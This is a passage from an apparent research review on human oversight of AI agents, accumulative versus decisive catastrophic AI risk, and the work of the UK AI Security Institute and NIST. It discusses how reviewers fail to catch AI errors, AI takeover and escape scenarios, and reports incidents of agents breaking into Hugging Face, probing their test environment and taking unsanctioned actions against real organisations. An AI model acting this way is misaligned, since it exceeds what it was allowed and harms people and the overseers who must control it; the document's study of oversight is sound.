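The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulated AI never made a mistake in the rounds that counted and people with one option only had to accept it. The experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong recommendation, which is what oversight is for. The participants were also amateurs, and nobody was in danger. The finding about responsibility is more useful. People who can only approve a recommendation don't feel that the decision is theirs, although a court or a newspaper may later hold them responsible for it. Faas and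 colleagues ask whether the law should require a human at all when the safest design leaves that person nothing to decide.

### From pilots to agents

The findings on lost vigilance should also hold for people who supervise fast and capable AI agents, since the loss depends on human attention and on how rare failures are. Automation bias should carry over too, and may get worse, because an agent, unlike an altimeter, can give fluent reasons for its choices.

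The findings about lost skill apply only partly to catastrophic AI risk. An airline can maintain its pilots' skill by having them fly by hand from time to time, because they learned to fly before they learned to supervise. Someone who oversees an agent that finds unknown software flaws may never have been able to find one herself, in which case practice can't restore the skill.

Research on cockpits is also mostly about handover, one of three kinds of oversight in the framework set out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). In a handover, the person takes control when the machine fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person has to notice that something is wrong. In synergy, the most demanding kind, person and machine together do better than either alone. The pilots of Flight 447 had an alarm and a clear moment of handover, as did the participants in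 the drone experiment. An agent that misunderstands its task usually gives no such signal, so its overseer starts with the harder job of detecting the error. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) adds that there may be no single moment at which to catch the error. It gives the hypothetical example of an agent that handles dozens of a professor's emails an hour. Each reply may be harmless, even though together they damage her relations with her collaborators.

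The findings about pilots also come from machines whose faults don't depend on the person watching. Ice can form on a sensor whether or not the crew is tired. But an agent trained on people's approval may come to make errors that people don't notice, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. This undermines the standard safety calculation that two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of errors at random will together miss only 1 per cent. If the remaining errors are ones that look right to people, both reviewers will tend to miss the same ones, and the second adds little.

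People who manage other people have solved some of these problems, but Baum and colleagues argue that their methods depend on things AI agents don't reliably provide. Employees learn an organisation's unspoken expectations over the years, and a manager can ask them whether they understand why something matters and get an informative answer.

Studies in which human oversight failed are therefore better evidence about catastrophic risk than studies in which it worked. If people can't reliably supervise a machine whose errors are accidental, they are unlikely to do better with one whose errors look right. Success in supervising a cooperative machine is much weaker evidence that people could supervise one that may not cooperate.

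### Designing for the overseer

None of this shows that oversight is hopeless. Elish notes that highly automated aircraft, which still have pilots, have made flying much safer. She also reports that Google's self-driving project abandoned cars that drive themselves until an emergency and then hand over to a person, after deciding that it couldn't solve the handover. That was a good decision, because it removed a task that people were likely to fail.

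A company can also use its reviewers' time better. The table is based on the earlier example of 10,000 daily actions and on the assumption that a reviewer catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions she sees.

| Arrangement | Review time a day | Harmful actions caught in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything, 30 seconds each | 83 hours | 90 |
| Review a random tenth, 30 seconds each | 8.3 hours | 9 |
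| Review the 200 actions that software flags, 2.5 minutes each | 8.3 hours | 81 |

In the last row, the software's flags include 90 per cent of the harmful actions. The reviewer does almost as well as the full team in a tenth of the time, and about one in 220 actions she reviews is harmful, instead of one in 10,000, which should help her stay alert. This depends on the software flagging the right things, so somebody still has to check a random sample of what it lets through. Companies can also require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or spending money, but this works less well when harm builds up from many small steps.

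A company can check whether reviewers really catch 90 per cent of errors by planting known errors among the actions they review, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. Planting five a day gives 100 after 20 days. A reviewer who catches 90 of them has a true rate of roughly 84 to 96 per cent for errors of that kind. The planted errors also make reviewers less surprised by real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. The method also can't measure how well reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

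Their other proposals include having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, rotating them between tasks, and barring anyone from approving work they benefit from. Most come from research on older technology, and nobody has yet tested the whole set on people supervising agents. Users may also resist, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI.

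Baum and colleagues would have an agent's owner do much of the oversight before the agent starts. The owner would write down the rules, the limits and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, then inspect the results and revise the rules. Gaube and colleagues likewise want several layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-generated report, developers might watch for a decline over thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the developers to retrain the model. If the radiologist missed an error, the next patient would still have other protection.

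These arrangements still need people with the authority to act. OpenAI's staff had a working alarm on 27 June and still advised letting the run continue, so better tools alone would not have been enough. Elish now heads evaluations in responsible development at Google DeepMind, and Data & Society (2026) announced her as a speaker at an August discussion of *The Oversight Fallacy*. She is in a position to influence how a frontier laboratory designs oversight jobs and to see who is blamed when one of its agents goes wrong.

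## Catastrophe by accumulation

The operators at Three Mile Island and the on-call staff at OpenAI faced accidents that someone could, at least in principle, have stopped at a particular moment. Some researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe that has no such moment, or one in which a final event brings down institutions already weakened by years of smaller harms. If they are right, the catastrophe would be starting in places where field researchers already work.

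### Two routes to ruin

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. On the decisive account, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event. The usual example is a superintelligent system told to make paperclips, which kills people so that nobody can switch it off, then uses up the planet's resources. On the accumulative account, many less severe disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

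She illustrates the accumulative account with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments can't restore order because people no longer trust any source of news, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

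Kasirzadeh's theory is that a modest shock could bring down a fragile society, but the shock in her story is a simultaneous attack on three continents, which many people would call decisive. The story supports the theory only if a society with healthy institutions would survive the same attack. Nobody can test that for the whole world, but researchers could compare how well towns with strong and weak institutions cope with the same blackout.

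In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that involves no shock. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well both because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. They think this need may matter more than the deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

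Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, so most people have money to spend and companies have a reason to make what people want. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes and military service has a reason to educate them and give them rights. States that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens more, and Kulveit and colleagues think they partly show how a state that lives on taxes from AI companies might behave. An ideology that destroyed its believers used to die out with them, but it might survive if AI systems could create and spread it without human believers.

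We also can't count on one of these systems to correct another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income out of AI profits. People can then buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". In their account, this can happen even if no AI seizes power and each one does exactly what its owner asks.

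The outcome could look like prosperity if disempowerment is relative, meaning that people stay comfortable but lose their influence over where society goes. If it is absolute, they can't secure even basic necessities. Bales concludes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

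Boudreaux, one of five researchers on a panel organised by RAND, an American policy research organisation, described a similar danger as a "slow-moving catastrophe". He thinks AI already affects mental health, journalism, elections and inequality, and that these effects could become catastrophic without superintelligence if they worsened. Two other panellists, Welburn and Kalra, denied that AI is an existential risk. Welburn could imagine the technology's owners taking all the wealth and making all the decisions, causing generations of harm, but he expected society to recover eventually.

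The three largely agree about the harms but disagree about whether people could recover from them. The disagreement is partly about values, since Boudreaux would count the loss of meaningful human activity as existential even if nobody died.

### Evidence that exists now

A gradual loss of human influence should produce evidence over a long period, whereas a sudden takeover by a future system would leave field researchers little to observe beforehand except precursors. People would come to depend on AI, lose skills, as overseers already can, and work in institutions that find it harder to operate without it. Researchers can measure all of this now. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly places much of the work of managing gradual loss of control downstream, where people integrate AI into society. Government researchers have also begun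 to study these changes, including those at the UK's institute who work on critical overreliance on AI.

The largest study so far, Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the company's own product, from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things or leave moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. In some, Claude agreed with users who believed that intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before replying.

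Severe cases of the first kind occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of any of the three, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated them above average, so a developer who trains a model on user approval might produce more of them.

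Sharma and colleagues suggest that these effects compound. Someone who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in circumstances shaped by those beliefs, and may drift away from what they value without noticing. This is plausible, but the study can't show it because the researchers analysed single conversations and did not follow anyone over time. Two of the researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the study is not an independent check on that paper's theory.

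### Do the harms add up?

For ordinary harms to accumulate into a catastrophe, they must persist or feed on one another faster than people repair them. Let D be the damage to an institution so far, r the share of the damage that remains a year later, and h the new harm each year. Then

D(next year) = r × D(this year) + h

The table shows the damage from one unit of new harm a year, starting from none. The figures are invented.

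| Share of damage that remains after a year | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 20 | 50 |
| 110% | 6.1 | 57 | 1,164 |

In the last row, damage causes more damage, as when a local newspaper closes and the rumours that replace it drive readers away from the next one. If 12 units of damage make an institution collapse, it does so in the ninth year in the last row but never in the 90 per cent row, where damage levels off at 10. A society can therefore suffer constant harm from AI indefinitely without coming any closer to collapse. This holds only if h, the new harm AI causes each year, stays the same. If h doubles, damage in the 90 per cent row levels off at 20 and the institution collapses.

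The table also shows why total damage is a poor test. After five years the 90 and 110 per cent rows differ by only two units, which a field study could easily miss, even though the first institution is safe and the second will eventually fail. Researchers would learn more by measuring r directly, which means watching how quickly people recover from a setback.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues account for recovery. He says they include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers while their society slides towards catastrophe. But workers have resisted new technology, as when the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and when film and television writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects countries to fare differently. The European Union,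 for instance, may absorb job losses better than the United States because it has stronger social protections.

Jedlička's criticism is fair but overstated. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account governments respond with more of it, and she allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance at length and conclude that companies and countries that hold back will lose to those that don't. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also doesn't expect resistance to be peaceful, since he thinks the most serious disruption may come from conflict over what people expect AI to do. He therefore gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but not to expect a safe outcome.

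Another objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites the way COVID-19 spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is weak evidence for a collapse without recovery.

### Thresholds and causes

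The accumulative account also needs a threshold beyond which recovery fails. Kasirzadeh doesn't settle how to find it or which early signs would show that it was close, and Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points among their unanswered research questions. The definition of permanent disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) helps a little, because it requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence alone is therefore not enough. A city depends on its water company, for example, but it hasn't lost control while voters can still get the managers replaced.

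This threshold is hard to see because people may not discover that they have lost the ability to reverse a decision until they try. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink too subtly for anyone to notice until it was gone, but suggests that longitudinal studies, which follow the same people or institutions over years, might detect this in time. In many natural systems, recovery from small shocks slows down as a tipping point approaches. If institutions behave similarly, a rise in r towards 100 per cent would be a warning even if nobody knew where the threshold was.

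Long trends also have many causes. Sharma and colleagues saw the rise in their rated conversations mainly after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models, but they don't claim that the models caused it. Different people may have started to leave ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more and confide in it. Trends in wages and in trust in government are even harder to interpret, because trade, taxation and politics affected both long before chatbots existed. Kalra told the RAND panel that AI is fuel on fires that were already burning. If so, evidence that institutions have weakened is not enough to show that AI weakened them.

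### The case for a decisive event

People who expect a sudden catastrophe have a good reply, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, gives the fullest version. It argues that even if human labour loses its value, people will still own the companies, land and machines, so they will receive the income and decide what the economy produces. A few owners and officials might end up with nearly all the power, which would be bad, but that is different from all of humanity losing it. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies are few enough to coordinate, and honest AI systems would tell them what is coming. On this argument, all of humanity would lose power only if AI were misaligned, so misalignment is the real danger.

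The notes do allow for scenarios in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved the technical problem of alignment. The writer guesses that these are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment, and suggests leaving most of the work on them until later. A gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with better AI to help them, whereas a takeover may not.

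The argument about ownership is strong against the claim that literally everyone would lose influence, but it gives little reason to think that the billions of people who own almost nothing would keep theirs. Owners also need a state to enforce their property rights, so the argument again depends on the state. The argument for waiting is weaker because it assumes that people will keep the ability to respond, which the accumulative account predicts they will lose.

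The two accounts can both be right. For example, a regulator that has lost the staff who could question a laboratory's safety claims is less likely to prevent a sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced systems alongside a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find.

### What a long study could track

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators such as labour's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the share of popular culture that people still create. These are worth collecting, but none shows whether people could reverse the trend. A field study that returned to the same hospitals, offices and households for ten years could track three things that would show this.

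| What researchers measure | Evidence for accumulation | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| How well staff handle a sample of cases without AI, once a year | Results fall every year, and retraining restores less each time | Results fall at first, then level off, or retraining restores them |
| What happens when an organisation tries to withdraw or restrict an AI system | Attempts fail more often or take longer, even when managers want them | Attempts keep succeeding at about the same cost |
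| How heavily the same people rely on AI for personal decisions | Heavy users stay heavy users and lose other sources of advice | People rely on it during a crisis and then stop |

Each measure can be misread. Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill is not always a loss of power, since someone who can use GPS is no worse off for being unable to navigate by the stars. The yearly test should therefore cover the skills staff need to notice and overturn a bad decision. Organisations that stop trying to withdraw AI systems may be satisfied with them or may have given up, and researchers would have to interview staff to find out which.

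To separate the effect of AI from other changes over ten years, researchers would compare places that adopted it early with similar places that adopted it late. If countries diverge, as Jedlička argues they will, there should be contrasts to study. Even clear results in the middle column would show only that damage lasts in the places studied, not how much damage a society can bear.

Researchers also need to make the comparison before every office adopts AI, because afterward they will have nowhere to measure how people work without it.

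## Research on societal impact inside government AI institutes

A study that follows the same hospitals and offices for ten years needs steady funding and access, which governments are better placed than most to provide. Some governments also run institutes that test frontier models for dangerous abilities. At Britain's AI Security Institute, some staff measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack on a simulated network, while others study how people come to rely on chatbots. Field research seems most likely to inform official judgments about catastrophic risk at institutes like this one, which do both kinds of work.

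### From Safety to Security

The institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It concentrated on dangers such as chemical weapons and losing control of a superintelligent system, though Meyer (2025) noted in Fortune that it also had "a partial focus" on societal risks such as misinformation and bias. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute.

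Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. His department would address bias through other schemes, one of which supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination". Kyle used "socio-technical" much as OpenAI had when it announced Superalignment, to describe problems that others should handle.

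He also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told reporters that it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025). The AI Now Institute still objected to the turn towards defence and national security, and the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a potentially dangerous narrowing. It noted that English speakers use "safety" for things that may be faulty in themselves, such as aircraft, and "security" for protection against an attacker.

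A misaligned model fits neither word well, because it may behave like an attacker even though nobody intends it to attack anyone. Kyle kept such models in the institute's remit, ending his letter with a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

The clearest loss was research on bias, which matters more to the people whom biased tools treat unfairly than to anyone estimating catastrophic risk. But research on other social effects grew. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published less than three months after the institute changed its name, lists a programme called Societal Resilience as a new activity for 2025.

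### The societal teams

The agenda covers six areas of risk. Four concern what models can do or help people to do: cyberattacks, dangerous science, crime, and autonomous systems that escape control. The other two are Societal Resilience, which covers the effects of wide deployment, and Human Influence, which covers manipulation and persuasion. The Societal Resilience researchers planned to combine figures on AI use with interviews, case studies and field observations. They wanted to focus on sectors where people encounter AI in ways they can't control or consent to.

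That summer, the UK AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* set out the team's approach. Its premise was that "the greatest risks from new technologies rarely come from the technology itself", but from how people deploy and adopt them. The institute's Autonomous Systems team starts from the concern that models may become able to cause catastrophic harm on their own. The institute therefore has teams on both sides of the dispute and has not settled it.

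The UK AI Security Institute's Societal Resilience team prioritized four risks that current or near-term frontier systems make possible, that could cause serious harm, and that the team could feasibly track and reduce. The institute's June 2026 advertisement for a *Research Engineer* on a team called Societal Impacts has a different list of priorities.

| Priority in 2025 | What the team feared | Closest risk area in the 2026 advertisement |
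|---|---|---|
| Critical overreliance | Accidents or widespread failures where energy grids, supply chains or telecoms depend on AI | None |
| Emotional dependence | Manipulation of users and unhealthy attachment to AI companions | Harm to psychological wellbeing |
| Fraud and crime | More convincing scams, at greater scale and speed | Criminal activity and malicious social engineering |
| Financial instability | Crashes or shortages of ready money caused by interacting agents | None |

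The 2026 list adds harm to people's trust in information. The two priorities without a counterpart concern the risks that lead most directly to a catastrophe, and overreliance is close to the accumulative risk of the previous section. The institute may not have dropped them, since the advertisement gives examples rather than a complete list and does not explain how the new team relates to the old one. But the advertisement doesn't show whether British officials still study dependence on AI in power grids.

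The Human Influence team works mainly through laboratory studies with human participants. In a 2026 advertisement, the UK AI Security Institute said the team studies when, why and how frontier systems influence people's attitudes and behaviour, including through advice and deception. The team's recent projects include a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, and a paper on how the phrasing of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter.

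### Twenty grants

The UK AI Security Institute also pays outsiders to do this research. In April 2025, its *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 Systemic AI Safety grants of up to £200,000 each, chosen from more than 300 applications. More than 150 reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice.

Several of the projects are the kind of field research that critics of laboratory testing have asked for. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham received money to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. Britain's workplace safety regulator is studying AI in high-hazard industries, which include refineries like the one at Texas City. Other projects look at how automation affects operators' skills, how local councils decide whether to adopt AI, and how hospitals oversee language models. The list also includes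 purely technical work, such as a framework for running AI models on confidential data.

These choices came after the change of name, so the new focus on security evidently did not exclude courts, councils and trade unions. The sums are small, however: twenty grants of £200,000 total at most £4 million, while the Alignment Project, which the institute runs with partners to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend, had £27 million by February 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the institute also supports societal research through a separate Challenge Fund.

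### What agents can reach

The institute's most substantial published study of AI in use, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), examines the tools that people give to AI agents. A language model by itself only produces text, so to send an email or move money it has to call a tool, a program that acts on its behalf. Most large developers support a common standard for this, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers agents one or more tools, such as access to a calendar.

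Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates and anything that was not a real server left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. Stein used monthly downloads from two public software registries as a rough measure of use. The registries covered 3,854 of the servers and about a quarter of the tools.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. The tools ranged from general-purpose ones, such as those that control a web browser, to narrow ones, such as a tool that only transfers a particular cryptocurrency. The model also matched each tool to a kind of work in O\*NET, an American government database of occupations. As a measure of stakes, Stein used ratings from an O\*NET survey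 that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer.

Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81 per cent of the time on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts. Six people checked the division between general and narrow and agreed with it 72 per cent of the time, but the chance-corrected score was only 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement.

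| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | 177,000 |
| Server downloads a month | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Share of use that goes to action tools | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Share of use that goes to general-purpose tools | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers showing signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

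Software development and other computing work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Most action tools served occupations with medium stakes. Finance was the exception and had more tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the general pattern. Many of the new payment tools handled cryptocurrency, where users may be unable to reverse a transfer. In other high-stakes fields, the tools mostly did minor tasks. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

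The exact percentages are uncertain. Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so 1,000 downloads of a server with eight action tools and two others count as 8,000 uses of action tools, even if agents only used the other two. A developer who installs the same server on 100 virtual machines is counted 100 times. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, also puts the starting share of action tools at 24 per cent instead of 27. But none of these problems easily explains a rise to 65 per cent, and the share rose even more among tools from registered companies, from 21 to 71 per cent.

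### Does this measure dangerous autonomy?

Stein acknowledges that the study did not measure risk directly. It distinguishes an agent's action space, meaning what its tools let it do in the world, from its autonomy, meaning how far the user's settings let it work without human direction. A coding agent that asks permission before every command may have the same tools as one whose user has switched off permission requests. Evidence on autonomy must come from other sources, such as a survey Stein cites in which 68 per cent of people who deploy agents allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

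The stakes ratings can mislead too. They place computer administration in the middle because the people who do that work rate their decisions as moderately important. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used the skills of computer administrators and programmers. A tool that runs code may be medium-stakes in an office but very dangerous when an agent uses it to try to escape its environment.

The study would also have missed the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's agents worked inside the company with a private service that no public registry listed. Stein warns that the method misses private tools and will stop working if agents start to write their own tools as they need them. The growth of general-purpose tools is another problem, because a record that an agent has a web browser gives almost no information about what the agent does with it.

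Even so, the study provides evidence about where agents are used, which tests of models can't. Evaluators usually have to guess how likely a model is to end up in a particular setting. Stein's figures suggest that settings in which an agent can change things as well as read them have become common. Stein argues that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while its tools determine whether the misbehaviour does any harm. If many agents run on one model, a fault in it affects all of them at once, and the damage depends on what they can access. Both sides of the dispute could accept this sociotechnical account of misalignment.

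Watching what enthusiasts build, as the study did, may also give officials a few months' notice of what ordinary users will have. For example, a volunteer published a tool connecting agents to Google Calendar in December 2024, Anthropic added a similar feature for its customers in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August. One example can't establish how often this works. The institute carried out the project with the Bank of England, and financial officials have statutory powers to ask banks what their agents are doing.

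### The American programme

In the United States, realistic testing has been run separately from tests of dangerous capabilities. In spring 2024 NIST, the standards agency, launched a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Its lead at the time, Reva Schwartz, told Biometric Update that ARIA would "consider AI beyond the model". Developers submit AI applications, which NIST studies at three levels. According to NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, the agency tests what the model does, has people try to make the model misbehave, and then runs what it calls field tests.

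These field tests fall short of field studies. NIST says they pair people with AI applications under "controlled real-world conditions", in scenarios it designed around specific risks. Volunteers acting out a scenario give a more natural picture of use than a benchmark does, but they have no colleagues, night shifts or manager pressing them to clear a queue. ARIA would probably have missed what Elish and Watkins found among the nurses at Duke. However, NIST can repeat a scenario with several applications and compare them, which nobody can do on a hospital ward.

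Five organisations took part in the pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes its methods, which included labelling the dialogues and giving the testers questionnaires. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the pilot looked at impacts that could arise in many sectors, such as misinformation, harmful content and flawed reasoning. None of these impacts is specific to catastrophe, though flawed reasoning could matter a great deal in a control room. NIST also stressed that ARIA does not certify products.

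At ARIA's launch, NIST said the results would support testing by the US AI Safety Institute, the British institute's counterpart. The US institute later dropped "safety" from its name, as the British one had. It still had its original name in December 2024, when the two institutes jointly tested an OpenAI model. By July 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and their joint work concerned the cyberattack skills of a model called Kimi K3.

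ARIA has survived too. NIST lists a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, dated 18 September 2026. Schwartz, who belonged to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, did not author the manual or the pilot report. The programme's survival may have been helped by its being a general effort to improve measurement that didn't depend on the institute's name or politics. But the manual is a guide for other people to run such tests, not evidence that the officials who judge frontier models use the results.

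### The case for social scientists in government

In *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a Data & Society brief from May 2024, Oduro and Kneese argue that governments need different staff for this work. They observe that older methods for finding an algorithm's harms began with a known use, so an assessor could list who a hiring tool would affect and how. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so someone has to find out what people do with it. Oduro and Kneese think anthropologists, sociologists and user experience researchers are trained to do this.

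Oduro and Kneese support the claim with cases. Social scientists have long worked with community organisations, with federal support, on audits of the American housing market that revealed discrimination against Black buyers and tenants. Researchers at the University of Washington recorded their own use of generative AI over several months and found subtle prejudice against disabled people in some results. Oduro and Kneese also cite official reports on two self-driving car crashes, which found that the cars had appropriate safety features but operators rarely used them. That explanation has limits, because in the Tempe crash Uber itself had switched off Volvo's automatic braking.

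Catastrophes are too rare to study with audits like those used in housing, so the cases show the value of social science for common harms better than for rare ones. The argument about open-ended uses applies more easily to catastrophic risk, because an evaluator testing a model for dangerous behaviour also needs to know what people will connect it to.

Oduro and Kneese recommend that American government agencies hire experts in the humanities and social sciences, include them in writing standards, and require sociotechnical evaluation from companies that sell AI to the government. They ask for posts that do not also demand technical skills. ARIA's first team came fairly close to this, since its leaders' fields included linguistics, psychology and "humanistic social science", according to NIST's *Real World Matters*. The British advertisement of June 2026 is for an engineer, so it requires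 candidates to write "scalable, maintainable Python code" and lists a background in social science only as desirable. It also says the team draws on behavioural and social science. Still, a team whose projects are experiments and data pipelines may gradually stop doing the interviews and observation that the 2025 agenda promised.

*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) rejects the common advice that researchers should simply translate their findings into policy language. Drawing on two case studies, it argues that research becomes part of AI governance through meaningful relationships with policymakers. If so, a team inside government has a large advantage over a university department. The British institute advertises its "direct lines" to the prime minister's office, and the Bank of England was its partner for the study of agent tools. This closeness also makes the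 team vulnerable, because a minister who can act on its research can also end it. Kyle took bias off the institute's agenda with one announcement, which he could not have done to a university.

### Beside each other or together

Some documents connect the societal teams to judgments about catastrophe. In the 2025 agenda, the Human Influence researchers describe a game in which one player questions another by chat to work out their gender, and the other may lie. An AI system can play either role. The researchers want to know how well it reads and manipulates people, and they call such behaviour "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". An AI system trying to escape might well start by deceiving a member of staff. The researchers also planned to advise colleagues on cyberattacks that use social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access.

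Sociotechnical thinking has also entered the institute through safety engineering. The Autonomous Systems team uses methods from aviation and nuclear power to map how people might lose control of AI. One of these methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is based on Leveson's idea of safety as control. The team also wanted to diagram the control systems at AI companies to find their weak points. So the researchers who worry most about misaligned models already treat the company as part of the system, and they learned to do so from safety engineers rather than from the institute's social scientists.

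Elsewhere, research on societal impact and research on catastrophic risk mostly appear side by side. The UK AI Security Institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, found that models' success rates on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, though it found no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. The report covers early signs of AI's effects on society under a separate heading. Nine of the institute's staff also served in the secretariat of the international report by Bengio and colleagues, which covers both subjects, but serving in the secretariat means organising the report, not supplying its evidence.

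Publications lean towards capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 19 posts between 8 June and 26 October 2026, and only one, on whether AI systems admit to being AI, comes from a societal team. A blog is a poor measure of research, and the institute says some of its work is too sensitive to publish. A finding about overreliance, for example, may have changed a confidential briefing. But the firmest public links between the institute's societal research and its work on catastrophic risk are plans from 2025, and there is no comparable evidence that a field finding changed how the institute tested a model or how worried it was.

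Evaluators who test whether an agent would do harm have to decide which tools to give it, and they could use Stein's data to choose the tools that agents outside the laboratory usually have. Their results would then apply to agents as they are currently deployed, and a change in those tools would be a reason to test again.

The institute itself has also become a subject for study. In April 2026 its engineers put an AI agent in an isolated test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. In late summer the institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". By October it had published an account of its security changes and an analysis of why the model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attacked a software supply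 chain. The institute had the same kind of accident as the companies it tests. It employs researchers who know how to interview people and observe them at work, and its own evaluation staff would be a good first group to study.

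## Studying AI laboratories and the safety community

The British institute's evaluators and the staff of the companies that build AI models work with models before the public sees them. If a laboratory is a social setting, as Chen and Metcalf concede, field researchers can start work there without waiting for a release. Some people have already tried, mostly asking either why so many people in AI expect a catastrophe or how a company decides that a model is safe enough. Findings about a company's decisions have much more bearing on whether an accident will happen.

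### A community and its forums

Shazeda Ahmed kept meeting people from the AI safety movement at conferences when she was a graduate student at Berkeley. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began to fund them on a large scale. Ahmed wanted to know how the money would affect an already close-knit group, as she told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. FTX then went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

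In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and her co-authors ask how the AI safety community is "developed and maintained through social, intellectual, and organizational practices". They examine four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in longtermism, extinction and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) have merged into an epistemic community, meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

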